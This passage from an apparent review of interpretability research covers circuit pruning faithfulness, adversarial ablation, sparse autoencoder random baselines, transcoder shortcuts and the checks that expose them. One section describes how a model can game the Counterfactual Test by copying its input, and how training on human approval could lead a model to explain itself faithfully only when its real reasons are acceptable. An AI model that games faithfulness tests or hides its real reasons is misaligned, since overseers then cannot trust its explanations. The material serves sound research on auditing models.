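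In the original study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, one circuit predicted mistakes that the full model then made. Drori's circuits lack this kind of evidence. The paper also calls circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". Drori's results show that small size, low task loss and a plausible explanation are not enough to establish that a circuit is right, but they don't show that the original study's circuits are wrong.

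### The replies, and ablation chosen by an adversary

One commenter praised the evidence that nodes change their behaviour, but was surprised that using zeros rather than averages gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. The effect of this choice may therefore depend on the model or the task.

Drori had also cited earlier studies in which applying similar masks to networks with random weights gave good results on image tasks. Another commenter argued that if you search enough scrap metal, you will eventually find something that works as a screw, but that this doesn't make real screws uninformative. The commenter attributed the random-network result to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large untrained networks contain small ones that train well, but conceded this point after a reply that those small networks still need training, whereas the masked ones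 had none. The screw argument is still partly right, because a method that finds circuits in random networks may also find real ones in trained networks, but its user then needs another way to tell which circuits are real.

In reply, a commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, said they had seen similar problems there and proposed having an adversary choose which nodes to switch off. After the researcher picks the nodes to keep, a second optimiser would search the others for the subset that raises the loss most when switched off.

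In the earlier example, the adversary would restore the nodes worth −3 and −2, and the score for "is" would fall from 5 to 0. If the discarded nodes did not matter, restoring any combination of them would leave the answer unchanged. An adversary that chose separately for each input could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit, so the commenter's group makes it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs.

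*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) built this idea into a training method. It split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple components. Training favours splits in which each input needs few components and the output changes little when an adversary removes or weakens the rest. A correction term ensures that all the parts add up to the original weights.

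This target is much harder to satisfy by cancellation. But once the adversary is part of training, surviving its attacks is no longer independent evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected. This is only a proof of concept, but it is some evidence of another kind, because training had not directly optimised for such edits to work.

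### A test that a copied input can pass

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and developers might want to train them to do so faithfully. A common measure is the Counterfactual Test, which inserts a word into the input and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word. The score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention.

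*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model. The model was judging whether a description of a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Adding "grayish" before "building" changed its answer from "neutral" (99.8% probability) to "entailment" (93.8%). The model's explanation did not mention "grayish", so it failed the test.

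They also prove that a model can get a perfect score on the Counterfactual Test without revealing anything about its reasons. They call a measure α-gameable if a model can score α even when the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of the words that affect its answers. The Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable on every dataset, where 1 is the maximum score. The proof uses a model that answers at random and repeats the whole input as its explanation. Its explanations therefore mention every inserted word, including any that changed its answer.

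The weakness is that the test does not penalise mentioning irrelevant words. Suppose 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer. A useful explainer mentions 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, while one that copies the whole input mentions all 100.

| Explainer | Counterfactual Test | Correlation between mention and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Copier | 1.00 | None |

A developer who selected models by the Counterfactual Test would choose the copier. Siegel and colleagues show that copying does not raise a model's score on tests based on correlation, or on a measure that compares how often explanations mention relevant and irrelevant words.

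The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training would produce one. Blocking one trick may also leave others. The correlation tests insert only adjectives and adverbs, so Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on these tests could learn to mention only those kinds of word. More seriously, if developers also train on human approval, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would object to its real reasons, which is when a faithful explanation matters most.

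### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers train the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) described earlier to reconstruct their input accurately with few active features, hoping that these features will match the ones the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, which strictly limits the number of active features per input, recovered 43%.

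The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting point. On activity from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the scores were close:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
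| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

But these baselines learned more than the word "random" suggests. The most successful one let each feature's direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable room for learning. With directions fixed, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs at the same settings. One measure of reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Even the baselines with fixed directions learned when each feature should be active. The study criticises the measures and does not conclude that SAEs are useless.

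### Transcoders that take shortcuts

A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it models the layer's calculation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how sparsity can make a transcoder learn the wrong calculation. The original model takes the absolute value of each input number, and a transcoder normally learns this with separate features for each number. When the training data often repeats one input whose first three numbers are 1 and whose others are 0, the transcoder adds a feature that recognises this whole input. That input then activates one feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty, although the original model has no mechanism specific to that input.

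Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes the way the original does. This removed the memorised feature, though some other features still differed slightly from the expected ones. He warns that a transcoder might meet this requirement with features that have large weights but are barely active. He calls the note very preliminary.

Cross-layer transcoders have another way to use fewer features, because one feature can contribute to the outputs of many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests them on a network with known weights. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs and returns yes only if the first two differ and the last two differ. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

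The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder therefore represents the computation as one step, but the network can no longer produce the answer when its second-layer neuron is deleted.

The training loss encourages this shortcut. Activating a feature in the second layer adds to the sparsity penalty, while letting an active first-layer feature write to another layer adds little. In a common version of the penalty, writing equally to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one.

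The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer transcoders and ordinary transcoders sometimes produce sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but nobody knows what the model actually computes. The toy network shows that the incentive exists, but not how often it matters in a large model.

### Safeguards and their blind spots

One safeguard is to judge a model or circuit by a measure that played no part in producing it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) includes this in its definition of a faithful circuit, which says the test of fidelity should differ from the pruning criterion. A held-out measure reveals tricks that work only on the training score, and if its noise is independent, it also corrects the overstated score of the selected candidate. It does not reveal flaws that both measures share. The SAE measures were not training targets, yet they barely separated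 trained SAEs from partly random ones. A measure also stops being held out if developers keep revising a method until it scores well on that measure.

Using several tests reduces this risk. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for studying circuits, describes a circuit that recovered 85% of a model's tendency to refuse requests under a mild intervention but pushed the model towards complying under a harsher one. A score that could not fall below zero would have hidden this reversal. *CircuitKIT* also compared ten methods of ranking a network's parts for pruning, on one model and task. Methods with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less accuracy after pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78. A circuit measure suited to explanation may therefore be a poor guide to which parts a developer can delete.

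Tests on nonsense tasks and random models reveal methods that can find a pattern anywhere. Drori's nonsense task showed this problem in pruning, and partly random SAEs showed that some measures were weak. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applies a related control to image networks. Any network with few connections is easier to divide into modules, so the study compares each pruned network with copies whose weights have been shuffled into different positions. It also compares circuits only at equal fidelity, since a less faithful circuit can be smaller. With these controls, pruning made the weights more modular but not the computation.

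Such controls test a method in general and can't guarantee that a particular result is correct. A method that fails on every nonsense task could still select the second-name rule on a real one. Interpreting the controls also requires judgement, because nobody has established how much larger than 10 nodes the nonsense circuit should have been.

Deleting a circuit is a useful check on an individual result. In the *Sparse Transformer* study described earlier, deleting 11 random neurons barely changed the probability of the predicted word, while deleting a 20-neuron circuit cut it to a fifth or less in 11 of 16 cases. In some of the other cases, the circuit could produce the word on its own, but much of the word's probability remained after the circuit was deleted, which suggests that the model had a second route to the same answer. This test detects a circuit that leaves out such a route, but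 it can miss one that has the right nodes in the wrong roles, because deleting those nodes would still harm the model.

Testing on shifted inputs exposed the second-name rule and would expose many other shortcuts. But someone has to think of the right shift and know how the full model behaves on it. The test also cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same answer. For example, the cross-layer transcoder matched its network on every valid input, and only an intervention inside the network revealed the missing step.

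Human tests show when a measure has improved without helping people. If participants take as long with the two-leaf tree as with the four-leaf one, reducing the leaf count hasn't helped them. But people can also understand a false explanation. Drori's circuits looked sensible, and they might have scored well in a user study of how easily people followed them. Human tests are also noisy, so a developer who tries many models and keeps the one with the best user score will overestimate how easy it is to understand.

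Building a constraint into a model's design so that it always holds exactly prevents a failure rather than detecting it. The trees and additive models described earlier make the predictions themselves, so no separate circuit could misrepresent them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, every token's score is exactly the sum of its parts, however strongly the model is optimised. But an exact sum does not prevent concept leakage. Changes to a network's design can also have side effects. For example, softmax linear units made some features easier to read but hid others.

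The guarantee is most useful when the whole model is small enough to read. A tree with compound questions would still mislead someone who looked only at its leaf count, but anyone who read the tree would see every condition it tests.
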